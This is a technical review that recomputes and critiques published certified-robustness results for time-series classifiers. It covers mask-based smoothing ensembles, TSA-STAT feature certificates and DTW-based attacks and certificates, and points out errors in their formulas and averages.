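The argument for self-ensembling uses the margin, which is the winner's score minus a rival's score on one noisy copy. If the margin follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, it is positive, and the winner beats the rival, with probability Φ(μ/s). Averaging over masks should reduce s without changing μ, which raises the winner's vote share. With two classes and unlimited draws, Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a radius of exactly σ·μ/s, so halving s would double the radius.

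How far s falls depends on how differently the network responds to the five masks. Dong and colleagues show that averaging m outputs multiplies the variance by (1 + ζ(m − 1))/m, where ζ is the correlation between the outputs under two different masks. Averaging five uncorrelated outputs would reduce the variance to a fifth. But ζ should be high here, because the five outputs share the same network and noise, and each mask keeps 90% of the readings.

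The proof assumes that the network is locally linear, meaning that its scores change in proportion to the noise. Under that assumption, ζ is 0.9, which multiplies the variance by 0.92. The masks also delete a tenth of the noise along with the readings, which multiplies the variance by another 0.9. The published derivation uses 0.81 for this second factor, but a mask of zeros and ones gives 0.9. Together, these reduce the variance by 17% and s by 9%, so the radius should grow by about 10%.

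With InceptionTime, σ = 0.4 and binomial masks, ACR rises by 6% on CricketX and by 2% on CricketY and CricketZ. Variance reduction could account for gains of this size, but not for the gain on ChlorineConcentration, where ACR more than doubles from 0.243 to 0.532.

Local linearity is also implausible at these noise levels. On ChlorineConcentration, a typical noise vector with σ = 0.4 has an l2 length of 5.2, and a mask alone moves the series by about 4. Belkhouja and Doppa found pairs of series in this dataset that are at most 0.3 apart. A network that separates these pairs can hardly have linear scores over distances more than ten times as large.

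The other assumption is that masks leave the average output unchanged. Dong and colleagues support it with a plot for one ChlorineConcentration series, in which the winning class's average score with masks is close to that from the single network. The assumption clearly fails on SyntheticControl, where binomial masks reduce InceptionTime's accuracy at σ = 0.4 from 99.7% to 84.0%. It fails in general for a linear classifier without an offset, because deleting a tenth of the readings also shrinks the average margin by a tenth, which cancels the whole gain.

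Even if both assumptions hold, lower variance helps only where μ is positive. For a series on which the correct class loses on average, a smaller s makes the wrong label more certain. With more than two classes, the proof shows only that a lower bound on the winner's probability rises; the probability itself may not.

Results on images also suggest that the gains will be modest. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* reports that standard ensembles certify only marginally more than a single model, and proves that, for sufficiently smooth models, an ensemble needs diverse gradients and large confidence margins. Five masks on one network do little to create diverse gradients. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* also builds an ensemble inside one network, but uses several output heads and a training constraint that encourages them to differ.

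### Radii, accuracy and training time

The table gives the results for InceptionTime at σ = 0.4. Each cell contains the ACR as reported, followed by the accuracy.

| Dataset | Single network | Five networks | Binomial masks | Continuous masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.243 (59.5%) | 0.361 (61.7%) | 0.532 (58.5%) | 0.540 (60.4%) |
| SyntheticControl | 0.902 (99.7%) | 0.912 (99.7%) | 0.808 (84.0%) | 0.776 (91.0%) |
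| CBF | 0.979 (100%) | 0.981 (100%) | 0.978 (99.9%) | 0.979 (100%) |
| CricketX | 0.814 (83.1%) | 0.862 (84.6%) | 0.862 (84.4%) | 0.874 (81.5%) |
| CricketY | 0.776 (83.6%) | 0.806 (82.8%) | 0.795 (80.5%) | 0.786 (80.5%) |
| CricketZ | 0.825 (83.1%) | 0.836 (84.6%) | 0.840 (83.8%) | 0.855 (83.8%) |

Dong and colleagues conclude that ensembles do better than single networks in almost every case, except for masks on the recurrent LSTM-FCN. For InceptionTime with binomial masks, this roughly holds for ACR, which is higher than the single network's in 23 of the 30 combinations of dataset and noise level, but not for accuracy, which is lower in 22. The five-network ensemble raises ACR in 25 combinations and lowers accuracy in only seven.

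Some of the accuracy losses are large. Binomial masks reduce MACNN's accuracy on ChlorineConcentration from 80.0% to 67.3% at σ = 0.1, and InceptionTime's on SyntheticControl from 98.7% to 45.0% at σ = 1.6. Many of the smaller differences mean little, since one standard error is about two percentage points on a Cricket test set of 390 series.

Masks reduce training time, as claimed. On ChlorineConcentration, the five-network ensemble took 4.9 times as long to train as the network with binomial masks, and on the other datasets the ratio was between 4.8 and 5.5. Masks don't reduce the computation needed for certification, because each noisy copy still passes through a network five times. One test series therefore takes 5,000 runs with either method, compared with 1,000 for a single smoothed network.

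Dong and colleagues also varied the number of masks and the share of readings kept. On ChlorineConcentration, certified accuracy stopped improving at about five binomial or ten continuous masks. On CricketX, it was highest when the masks kept nearly all the readings, and was then close to the certified accuracy of the network without masks. Binomial masks did more harm than continuous ones when they removed many readings, probably because a convolutional filter needs a few intact neighbouring readings to detect a shape.

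### The averages do not follow the image convention

Dong and colleagues cannot have computed the averages in their table by the image convention, under which a misclassified input counts as zero. They do not say this, but it follows from their numbers.

The single InceptionTime network on CricketX at σ = 0.1 has a reported ACR of 0.230 and an accuracy of 82.3%. With 1,000 draws, no series can have a radius above 2.46σ, or 0.246. Even if every correctly classified series reached this maximum, the other 17.7% would count as zero, so the average could be at most 0.823 × 0.246, or about 0.202, which is below the reported ACR.

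So the average either included the radii of misclassified series or left those series out. In either case, the image convention would give a value between about 0.19 and 0.20 instead of 0.230. The gap grows as accuracy falls. On CBF at σ = 0.4, the convention makes no difference because the single network classifies every test series correctly.

This affects the comparison between methods because masks often reduce accuracy. On SyntheticControl at σ = 1.6, InceptionTime with binomial masks has the highest ACR of the twelve classifiers, 1.469, but labels only 45.0% of the series correctly. The single network has an ACR of 1.182 and an accuracy of 98.7%. If the averages cover only correctly classified series, multiplying them by accuracy converts them to the image convention, giving 0.66 for the masks and 1.17 for the single network.

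Multiplying the average certified radius (ACR) by accuracy also removes the smaller lead that continuous masks have on CricketY. At σ = 1.6, MACNN with continuous masks has an ACR of 1.965, 21% higher than the single network's 1.619. Their accuracies are 62.1% and 75.4% respectively, so both products are 1.22. On ChlorineConcentration at σ = 0.4, the corrected ACR is still higher with masks, at 0.31 compared with 0.14 for the single InceptionTime network.

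Certified accuracy at fixed radii would avoid the problem, since it counts only correctly classified series. Dong and colleagues plot it for ChlorineConcentration and, in one comparison, CricketX, but their table does not include it. For CBF, however, the ACR of 0.979 at σ = 0.4 is so close to the maximum that at least 95% of the test series must have a radius of 0.5 or more.

### Radii above the printed bound

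Dong and colleagues calculate the radius with a formula by Li and colleagues rather than the later one by Cohen and colleagues. Li and colleagues' formula is based on the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the input moves by δ, the divergence of order t between the old and new distributions of noisy copies is t‖δ‖²/(2σ²). The divergence between the two distributions of votes cannot be larger than that, so the winner cannot change if a change would require a larger divergence.

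Let p be the lower bound on the winner's probability and q the upper bound on the runner-up's. The largest squared radius is then the maximum, over all orders t above 1, of

−(2σ²/t) · ln(1 − p − q + 2M), where M = ((p^(1−t) + q^(1−t))/2)^(1/(1−t)).

Dong and colleagues call this bound tight, but Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a larger radius for the same votes. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 1.03σ with the Rényi formula and 1.28σ with Cohen and colleagues'.

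If all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p is 0.9931 and q is 0.0069. The maximum is then near t = 1.4, and the radius is 2.03σ. No series should have a larger radius, so no average should be larger either. But the reported ACR for the single InceptionTime network on CBF at σ = 0.1 is 0.248, or 2.48σ, and several other averages are nearly as high.

The published settings and results therefore do not match. The program may have used about 5,000 draws, which would raise the Rényi limit to 2.49σ. Or it may have used Cohen and colleagues' formula, which allows 2.46σ with 1,000 draws, with a slightly looser confidence interval. The paper calls the interval multinomial but does not name the method. If there were 1,000 votes per series, the highest averages are only about 1% above what Cohen and colleagues' formula supports, so the mismatch does not overturn the results on CBF. But reproducing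 the radii would require knowing which formula produced them.

The printed procedure also has no step for abstaining. The Rényi formula gives the same value when p and q are swapped, so the procedure must first check that p is larger. Without this check, a series with 510 votes for one class and 490 for another gets a positive radius of about 0.08σ, even though the confidence limits overlap and the true winner is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains on such a series.

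### ChlorineConcentration under strong noise

The highest ACR in the table is 3.752, for InceptionTime with continuous masks on ChlorineConcentration at σ = 1.6, where the classifier's accuracy is 54.5%. At the lowest noise level, the same dataset has by far the smallest radii of the six, and Dong and colleagues call it the most susceptible to attack.

For each dataset, UC Riverside lists a default rate, which is the error from always choosing the most common class. For ChlorineConcentration this error is 46.74%, so 53.3% of the 3,840 test series belong to the largest of the three classes. At σ = 1.6, all twelve classifiers have accuracies between 53.7% and 55.1%. The classifier with the highest ACR labels only about 48 more series correctly than always choosing the largest class would.

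The radii also suggest that the classifiers have become nearly constant. For a given vote share, the radius is proportional to σ, so dividing ACR by σ shows how unanimous the votes are. The table lists this ratio for the single InceptionTime network. A completely unanimous vote gives a ratio of about 2.5.

| Dataset | σ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Accuracy at σ = 1.6 | Largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
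| ChlorineConcentration | 1.44 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 1.02 | 2.02 | 54.8% | 53.3% |
| SyntheticControl | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 1.56 | 0.74 | 98.7% | 16.7% |
| CBF | 2.48 | 2.47 | 2.45 | 1.97 | 1.28 | 93.1% | 33.6% |
| CricketX | 2.30 | 2.18 | 2.04 | 1.83 | 1.30 | 78.5% | 10.3% |
| CricketY | 2.26 | 2.14 | 1.94 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 77.4% | 9.5% |
| CricketZ | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.06 | 1.79 | 1.24 | 79.2% | 10.3% |

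On five datasets, the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an input agree less often as the noise gets stronger. On SyntheticControl, this loss of agreement eventually outweighs the larger σ, and the average certified radius (ACR) falls from 1.245 at σ = 0.8 to 1.182 at σ = 1.6. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes this pattern on images, where certified radii first grow with σ and then shrink as the noise spreads beyond the region where the classifier predicts that class.

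On ChlorineConcentration, the vote becomes more divided as σ rises to 0.4, then more unanimous again, even though the noise is now stronger than the signal. This happens when a network can no longer find the class in the noisy data and learns to give the most common label. The network can learn the task with less noise, since it reaches 82.1% accuracy at σ = 0.1. A count of the predicted labels would show whether its output is nearly constant at σ = 1.6, but the accuracy and radii together make other explanations unlikely.

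A classifier that always gives the same label would have a certified radius of 3.94 on every series at σ = 1.6. Its ACR, calculated as in Dong and colleagues' table, would also be 3.94, higher than any value they report. Under the image convention, its ACR would be 2.10, because series from the other two classes would count as zero.

In their critique of ACR, Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier, though useless, can reach an arbitrarily large ACR on any classification problem if it gets enough noisy copies of each input. In an example with two equally common classes and σ = 1, they compare a constant classifier with one that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input correctly. The constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), the lower with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the higher again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909) and at every larger number.

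The radius grows steeply as the vote nears unanimity. With σ = 1, raising the correct class's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.7 to the radius, as much as raising it from zero to 76%. Sun and colleagues show that training methods designed for smoothing benefit from this on images, gaining radius on easy inputs while losing accuracy on hard ones. The researchers themselves reached the best ACR so far on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard training examples and concentrating on easy ones.

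They recommend reporting the distribution of the correct class's vote share over the test set instead. This distribution shows certified accuracy at every radius and keeps hard inputs visible. For a near-constant classifier on ChlorineConcentration, it would have one peak near 100% for the largest class and another near 0% for the other classes.

### Attacks on the smoothed classifiers

Dong and colleagues also attacked their classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves an l2 ball of size ε. The smoothed classifiers use σ = 0.4. The table gives the share of attacks that succeed.

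| Dataset | ε | Undefended | Single smoothed | Five networks | Binomial masks | Continuous masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.25 | 98% | 55% | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| | 0.50 | 99% | 79% | 54% | 47% | 50% |
| | 1.00 | 100% | 96% | 93% | 84% | 87% |
| CricketX | 0.25 | 22% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| | 0.50 | 43% | 18% | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| | 1.00 | 67% | 32% | 25% | 33% | 39% |

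On CricketX, smoothing roughly halves the attack success rate, and more than halves it for larger attacks, without a large loss of accuracy. The five-network ensemble is the most resistant. Binomial masks add almost no resistance at ε = 0.5 and above, and continuous masks are slightly worse than the single smoothed network.

Masks appear to help most on ChlorineConcentration, where they reduce the attack success rate at ε = 0.25 from 55% to 24%. But the smoothed classifier with binomial masks labels only about 58% of the clean series correctly. The 24% cannot include series that were misclassified before the attack, because those make up about 42% of the test set. If it is a share of the correctly classified series, then about 44% of the test set is still labelled correctly under attack. At ε = 1.0, the masked classifier labels only about 9% correctly. Always predicting the largest class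 would give 53.3% accuracy at every attack size, since no perturbation can change the prediction.

A defence should therefore be compared with both this constant baseline and the undefended network. On CricketX, the baseline's accuracy is 10.3%, while the single smoothed classifier still reaches 64% to 74% at ε = 0.25, depending on which of the three networks it uses.

### The limit set by class separation

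No method can certify large radii on ChlorineConcentration for all classes at once. The certified balls of two correctly labelled series from different classes cannot overlap, so if the series are a distance d apart, at least one has a radius of d/2 or less. For the pairs that Belkhouja and Doppa describe, at least one radius is 0.15 or less.

This gives an upper bound on certified accuracy that can be calculated before training. For a radius r, the bound depends on k, the largest number of pairs of test series that belong to different classes and lie less than 2r apart, with no series in more than one pair. At most one series in each pair can count as certified, so with n test series, certified accuracy at radius r cannot exceed 1 − k/n. For example, if there were 384 such pairs closer than 0.3 among the 3,840 test series, no classifier could have a certified accuracy above 90% at radius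 0.15.

In the extreme case, each of the 1,795 series outside the largest class has its own close neighbour in that class. The ceiling is then 53.3%. The constant classifier reaches it by giving every series the same label, so no classifier could have higher certified accuracy at that radius. Belkhouja and Doppa do not report how many close pairs there are, so the actual ceiling for ChlorineConcentration is unknown. Finding them takes 7.4 million distance calculations, which is much less computation than the 3.84 million network runs needed to certify the test set once with 1,000 noisy copies per series.

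The origin of the data may explain why the classes lie so close together. The data come from a simulation that recorded chlorine levels at 166 pipe junctions every five minutes, 4,310 times in all. The archive contains 4,307 series of 166 readings each, which suggests that each "series" may be a snapshot of all the junctions at one moment rather than a record of one junction over time. Consecutive snapshots would then be almost identical, even when their class labels differ.

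## Certificates stated in statistical features

Dong and colleagues' certificates, like image certificates, measure change by Euclidean distance. Two years earlier, Belkhouja and Doppa had argued that this is the wrong measure for time series. Their framework, TSA-STAT (Time-Series Attacks via STATistical Features), instead compares two series by features such as the mean and standard deviation. It includes an attack, a training method and the earliest known certificate designed for time series. They tested it on the six UCR datasets that Dong and colleagues later used, and on HAPT, WISDM and Character Trajectories.

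### The argument against l2 balls

Time series often have sharp peaks and fast oscillations, and a series's class may depend on one of these details. A change with a small norm can therefore change the true class. An attack confined to a norm ball would then produce mislabeled examples, and adversarial training on them would train the network to make errors.

Belkhouja and Doppa support this with distances measured in their data. On HAPT, a standard image attack by Carlini and Wagner changed some readings by 1.5 or more, although many pairs of series from different classes differ by less than 1.5 at every reading. They found similar overlaps in most of the other datasets, including ChlorineConcentration. Adversarial training with three image attacks also reduced accuracy on clean test series.

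These findings are evidence only against balls that are large compared with the distance between classes. The stronger objection is to the balls' shape, because a small ball excludes harmless changes such as a slightly delayed peak.

### Features in place of a distance

In TSA-STAT, each feature gives one number per channel. Two series count as similar if, in every channel, each feature's values differ by no more than that feature's bound. An adversarial example is a series that is similar to the original but that the classifier labels differently.

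Belkhouja and Doppa started with nine features: mean, median, mode, standard deviation, interquartile range, skewness (how lopsided the distribution of readings is), kurtosis (how much weight it has in the extremes), root mean square and autocorrelation. They kept those that gradient descent could hold close to their original values on part of WISDM. Their experiments use the mean, standard deviation and root mean square, with either skewness or kurtosis.

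The root mean square is redundant, because its square is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. The choice also removed autocorrelation, which relates each reading to earlier ones. It was the only one of the nine features that depends on the order of the readings, so the remaining features do not change if the readings are shuffled.

The attack computes a new series as a polynomial of the old one, usually a₀ + a₁X + a₂X², with separate coefficients for each reading. Gradient descent chooses coefficients that produce the desired wrong label while keeping the features close to their original values. Belkhouja and Doppa present a proof that polynomials reach more adversarial examples than additive perturbations do. The result holds for their universal attacks, which apply the same coefficients to many series, but it cannot hold for a single series, because adding the right numbers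 turns a series into any other.

Adversarial training with these examples raised one network's clean accuracy on SyntheticControl from 90% to 97%, and another's on ChlorineConcentration from 83% to 96%. In plots of HAPT and WISDM, the attacked series are also about as close to their originals as those from a standard l2 or maximum-norm attack, and often closer. This is good evidence that the attack usually preserves the class. But the attack starts from a real series and may stay near it, which the definition of similarity does not require. Belkhouja and Doppa only conjecture that their definition suits time series better.

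### The certification algorithm

The certificate adapts the Rényi-divergence method that *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li et al., 2018) introduced for images. For a series X with n channels and T time steps, the user chooses a shift μ in each channel's mean and a covariance matrix Σ for the noise. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Draw one noise sample with mean μ and another with mean zero, both with covariance Σ. Add each to X and classify the two results.
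2. Repeat this 1,000 or 5,000 times and count the votes, which gives one vote distribution for the shifted noise and another for the zero-mean noise.
3. If the two distributions have different winners, decline to certify.
4. If the vote under shifted noise is unanimous, return the largest entry of μ as the bound.
5. Otherwise, compute the bound δ from that vote's two largest shares, p and q.

The last step uses Theorem 2, which gives δ² as the maximum, over all orders t other than 1, of

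(2/(t·S)) · (−ln(1 − p − q + 2M)),

where M is the same average of p and q as in Dong and colleagues' formula, and S is the sum of all entries of Σ.

The proof uses the same argument as Li and colleagues' formula. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) describes a general property which implies that the two vote distributions cannot diverge more than the two noise distributions. A small enough shift therefore cannot change the winning class. Belkhouja and Doppa write the divergence between the noise distributions in terms of the largest channel shift and solve for that shift.

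### Two series with the same features

Belkhouja and Doppa state that the classifier gives X's label to any series whose channel means differ from X's by at most δ. A pair of series contradicts this. Series A has 30 readings of −1 followed by 30 of +1, and series B is A in reverse. Both are z-normalised, so both have a mean of 0, but they are idealised versions of an upward and a downward shift, which are separate classes in SyntheticControl.

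Suppose a classifier labels A and B correctly and the algorithm returns δ = 0.1 for A. Both series have mean zero, so B lies within the bound and the certificate implies that it gets A's label, but the classifier gives it a different one. A smaller bound doesn't help, because the difference in means is exactly zero. Every z-normalised series has mean zero, so a certificate for any one of them could hold only if the classifier gave them all the same label.

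Adding the other features does not solve the problem. A and B both have a standard deviation and root mean square of 1, a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 1 (or −2 after subtracting the normal distribution's value of 3). Even if no feature may change, the set around A still contains B and every other rearrangement of A's readings. The l2 distance between A and B is 15.5, so ordinary l2 certificates easily separate them.

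The proof supports a much narrower claim. Adding noise with mean μ to X is the same as adding a constant offset to each channel and then adding zero-mean noise, so the proof covers only X and copies of X with such offsets. It also concerns the winner of the vote, whereas the stated guarantee is for the network's label on a single series without noise. Belkhouja and Doppa state something close to this narrower claim, for noise whose channel means lie within δ. Their next sentence, which begins "In other words", extends it to every series whose mean lies within δ.

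An l2 certificate of radius r already covers offsets of up to r/√T in a univariate series. For example, Dong and colleagues' average radius of 0.979 on CBF at σ = 0.4 corresponds to an offset of 0.087 standard deviations. If the system itself z-normalises each input, it removes offsets and needs no certificate for them.

Offsets matter where the absolute level carries information, as it can in accelerometer data, and where a sensor may be miscalibrated. Smoothing can handle them by adding one random offset to a whole channel instead of separate noise to each reading. For a univariate series, Cohen and colleagues' formula then certifies offsets of up to σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the lower confidence limit on the winning class's vote share. This bound does not shrink as the series gets longer, but it covers only offsets.

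### From the mean to the other features

Belkhouja and Doppa state in Lemma 2 that a certified bound on the mean yields bounds for other features. In the appendix, they derive bounds for the root mean square, skewness and kurtosis, treating the standard deviation as given.

For the root mean square (RMS), the paper uses the identity RMS² = mean² + (standard deviation)² and substitutes δ for the mean. But δ limits the change in the mean, so this substitution works only if the original mean is zero. The paper also leaves out the final square root.

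For skewness and kurtosis, they hold the readings fixed and vary the mean, μ, that the formulas subtract from them. They argue that the results always rise or always fall as μ increases, so the extreme value occurs at δ. But an offset moves the readings and their mean together, so neither feature changes. The argument for kurtosis would fail even if only the mean varied. For series A, the average of (reading − μ)⁴ is 1 + 6μ² + μ⁴, which falls until μ reaches zero and then rises.

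Even with correct algebra, these calculations would only give the values the features can take when the mean shifts. They would not prove that the label stays the same when the features change, which a certificate must do. For example, a classifier could label a series by whether its standard deviation exceeds 1. Adding a constant to every value never changes the label, so the true bound on the mean is infinite. But if the standard deviation is just below 1, a tiny increase changes the label. A bound on the mean therefore cannot imply a bound on the standard deviation.

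### The covariance matrix in Theorem 2

The narrower claim about offsets also needs a different formula. Theorem 2 has the noise covariance in the denominator, so weaker noise gives a larger bound for the same votes. Li and colleagues correctly put the variance in the numerator. With less noise, the same shift is easier to detect and produces a larger divergence between the two noise distributions.

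The error comes from the expression for the divergence between two Gaussian distributions, which should contain the inverse of the covariance matrix. Belkhouja and Doppa take this expression from *Rényi Divergence Measures for Commonly Used Univariate Continuous Distributions* (Gil, Alajaji and Linder, 2013). The multivariate entry in that paper's table of formulas lacks the inverse, although the single-variable entry correctly divides by the variance.

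Theorem 2 also leaves out the length of the series. The mean μ has one entry per channel, but the noise has a value for every channel at every time step. If these values are independent over time, their divergences add up, a property van Erven and Harremoës call additivity. An offset that lasts for 200 time steps then has 200 times the divergence in Theorem 2. A smaller problem is that S sums signed covariances, so negative entries reduce S and enlarge the bound, even though they do not cancel when two channels shift in opposite directions.

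A classifier that labels a univariate series of 100 readings by whether their mean is positive shows the size of the error. Suppose X has a mean of 0.03, the noise has variance 0.1 at each reading, and the preset shift is 0.01. About 90% of the votes under shifted noise are then "positive", and Theorem 2 gives a bound of about 3.2. But lowering every reading by just 0.04 makes the mean negative and reverses the vote.

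Belkhouja and Doppa list two advances over Li and colleagues: a full covariance matrix and a certificate for something other than Euclidean distance. They are wrong that the earlier method works only for univariate series, since Li and colleagues applied it to colour images, which have three channels. The full covariance matrix could still help when channels have different scales or units, provided the formula uses its inverse.

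### Certified results

The experiments use convolutional networks. Belkhouja and Doppa generate random covariance matrices for the noise, with a chosen value on the diagonal. They call this value σ, but it is a variance, so their σ = 0.1 means a standard deviation of 0.32.

On WISDM, with σ = 0.1, a preset shift of 0.01 and 1,000 repetitions, certified accuracy is 83% at a bound of zero and about 28% at a bound of 1. On HAPT, adversarial training with TSA-STAT examples raises certified accuracy by about 20 percentage points at a bound of zero and 10 at a bound of 1. On most of the datasets, this training gives higher certified accuracy than training on series with added Gaussian noise.

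The figures at zero do not depend on Theorem 2. They measure how often the classifier is right on noisy input, so the 20-point gain on HAPT is a real improvement in accuracy under noise. Belkhouja and Doppa describe the remaining 17% on WISDM as vulnerable to attack, but a series can also fail at zero because the classifier mislabels it without any attack.

The figures at a bound of 1 are not valid guarantees. An offset of 1 in all three channels of a WISDM series changes 600 readings and has an l2 size of 24.5. With this noise and 1,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues' method can certify an l2 radius of at most 0.78, which corresponds to an offset of 0.032. No method that uses only the vote shares under independent noise could certify an offset of 1. If the noise were a single random offset per channel, the limit would be about 0.45, still below 1.

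Under the printed formula, a series with three uncorrelated channels gets a bound above 1 if the winning class has only 76% of the votes and the runner-up has the rest. If 999 of 1,000 votes agree, the bound is 4.7. But if all 1,000 agree, step 4 applies and the bound is only 0.01, so the most stable series get the smallest bounds. Assuming the program follows the printed algorithm, none of the series in the 28% had a unanimous vote.

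Step 4 is needed because the algorithm uses raw vote shares, and the formula gives an infinite bound when the winner's share is exactly 1. Li and colleagues avoid the infinite bound by using confidence limits, which stay below 1. Step 4 also distorts the comparison between training methods, because a network whose votes are unanimous more often would appear less robust at every bound above 0.01.

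Belkhouja and Doppa also varied the noise and found that certified accuracy falls faster with a larger σ. They conclude that the classifiers are unstable under stronger noise. That may be true, but the bound in Theorem 2 shrinks as σ grows, so certified accuracy would fall faster even if the votes did not change.

Certified accuracy is low on Character Trajectories, which Belkhouja and Doppa attribute to the network's weak resistance to noise. Attacks made for that network fooled two recurrent networks in fewer than 6% of cases on this dataset, compared with 37% to 89% on the others. This dataset therefore provides no evidence that low certified accuracy predicts how well an attack will transfer to other networks.

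### Later uses

Almost all work on the certificate has come from the group that developed it. In a 2023 summary, Belkhouja and Doppa repeated Theorem 2 unchanged and stated the guarantee for the sum of the changes in all the features. The example of A and B also contradicts this version of the guarantee. Belkhouja's doctoral thesis, *New Directions in Robust Time-Series Machine Learning* (2024), lists the feature constraints and formal certificates among its contributions. There is no known independent application, correction or published critique of the certificate.

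Teaching slides from the same university, CySER's *Security of Time Series Machine Learning* (2025), repeat the guarantee and Lemma 2. They also show two examples of similar series, one that TSA-STAT handles well and one for which they describe TSA-STAT as "too complex". They then cover dynamic time warping, which aligns series in time before comparing them and so accounts for the order of the readings.

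## Certificates in distances that allow for timing

Suppose a sensor records a short pulse as x = (0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0), and a second sensor, which started recording one step earlier, records the same pulse as x′ = (0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0). The readings at steps 2 to 5 differ by 1, 2, 2 and 1, so the l2 distance is √10, or 3.16. Erasing the pulse from x gives a distance of 3.32, and halving its height gives only 1.66. A delay of one step is thus almost as large a change in l2 distance as losing the pulse. Several researchers have tried to state attacks and certificates in distances that treat a delay as a small change.

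### Dynamic time warping on six readings

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two series after stretching or compressing time to match them as well as possible. An alignment path is a list of index pairs (i, j), each of which matches reading i of one series to reading j of the other. The first pair matches the first readings, and the last pair matches the last readings. From one pair to the next, one or both indices increase by one. Every reading is therefore matched at least once, and the matches never cross. The DTW distance is the square root of the smallest sum of squared differences between matched readings over all alignment paths.

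For the two pulses, the path (1,1), (1,2), (2,3), (3,4), (4,5), (5,6), (6,6) matches only equal readings, so their DTW distance is zero. Matching each reading to the one at the same time step is also a valid path, and its cost is the squared l2 distance. DTW distance therefore never exceeds l2 distance.

Unlimited stretching would make very different recordings look alike. In an electrocardiogram, for example, the diagnosis may depend on the interval between two waves. Most users therefore set a warping window w, which allows a pair (i, j) only if i and j differ by at most w. With w = 1, a delay of one step does not increase the distance, but a delay of two steps usually does.

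A computer finds the best path by filling in a table. Each cell holds the squared difference between its two readings plus the smallest value among the cells above, to the left and diagonally above left. The table compares x with a delayed, taller pulse, y = (0, 0, 2, 4, 1, 0), for w = 1.

| | y₁ = 0 | y₂ = 0 | y₃ = 2 | y₄ = 4 | y₅ = 1 | y₆ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | | | | |
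| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | |
| x₃ = 3 | | 10 | 2 | 2 | | |
| x₄ = 1 | | | 3 | 11 | 2 | |
| x₅ = 0 | | | | 19 | 3 | 2 |
| x₆ = 0 | | | | | 4 | 2 |

The last cell contains 2, so the DTW distance is √2, or 1.41, while the l2 distance between x and y is 3.46.

Filling in such a table for every pair of series is slow, so search programs first compute a number that is faster to calculate and cannot exceed the DTW distance. The Keogh lower bound uses an envelope around x. At each time step, the upper edge U is the largest reading of x within w steps, and the lower edge L is the smallest. The bound is the l2 norm of the amounts by which y lies outside the envelope.

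| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper edge U | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower edge L | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Part of y outside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slack | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Only the fourth reading of y leaves the envelope, by 1, so the lower bound is 1. DTW has to match this reading to x₃, x₄ or x₅, none of which is above 3, so the match adds at least 1 to the DTW distance. The slack in the last row is the distance from x to the farther edge of the envelope, which is how far a reading can move without raising the lower bound. The DTW certificate depends on this slack.

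### An attack and a defence without a certificate

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, built DTW-AR, an attack that looks for misclassified series at a small DTW distance from the original. Computing the best path at every step would be too slow, so the attack picks one path at random and keeps the distance along it small. The DTW distance is the minimum over all paths, so a small distance along any one of them guarantees a small DTW distance. An optional penalty favours series farther from the original in l2 distance, which l2 attacks miss. Random paths that strayed far from the diagonal produced series that no longer resembled the original, so Belkhouja and colleagues excluded those paths.

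With full access to a network, DTW-AR found an adversarial example for every series and every target label. Adversarial training on these examples raised accuracy on clean data in Heartbeat, a multivariate dataset, from 70% to 75%. It also raised accuracy on AtrialFibrillation, but its test set has only 15 series. *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, a 2022 paper by the same three researchers, describes another training method that can use a DTW-based distance, but neither method provides a certificate.

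Belkhouja and colleagues prove that the set of series within a given DTW distance of an input contains every series within the same l2 distance, and more. They take this as evidence that DTW suits time series better. But they object to l2 balls because some of the series inside belong to another class, and the DTW ball of the same radius contains those series too. DTW helps only if a DTW ball with a smaller radius still covers the delays of interest.

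### Percentile smoothing of an anomaly score

In *Fortifying Time Series*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) derived what they describe as the first certificate stated in DTW distance. The work concerns anomaly detection, where a detector slides a short window along a long recording and labels each window normal or anomalous. Liu and colleagues name the classification of whole series as future work.

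The detector scores each window and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold γ. Such scores usually have no upper limit, so a few extreme values can dominate the average over noisy copies of a window. Liu and colleagues therefore use percentile smoothing, which Chiang and colleagues introduced for object detection in images. The smoothed score h_p(x) is the value below which a share p of the scores fall when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the window. With their default of p = 0.5, it is the median.

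For every window within l2 distance r of x, the smoothed score lies between two other percentiles of the scores at x. Their levels are

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

With p = 0.5 and r = σ = 0.5, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the 84th percentile of the score at x is below the threshold, no change of l2 size 0.5 or less can trigger an alarm. To certify a window that does trigger an alarm, the 16th percentile must be above the threshold.

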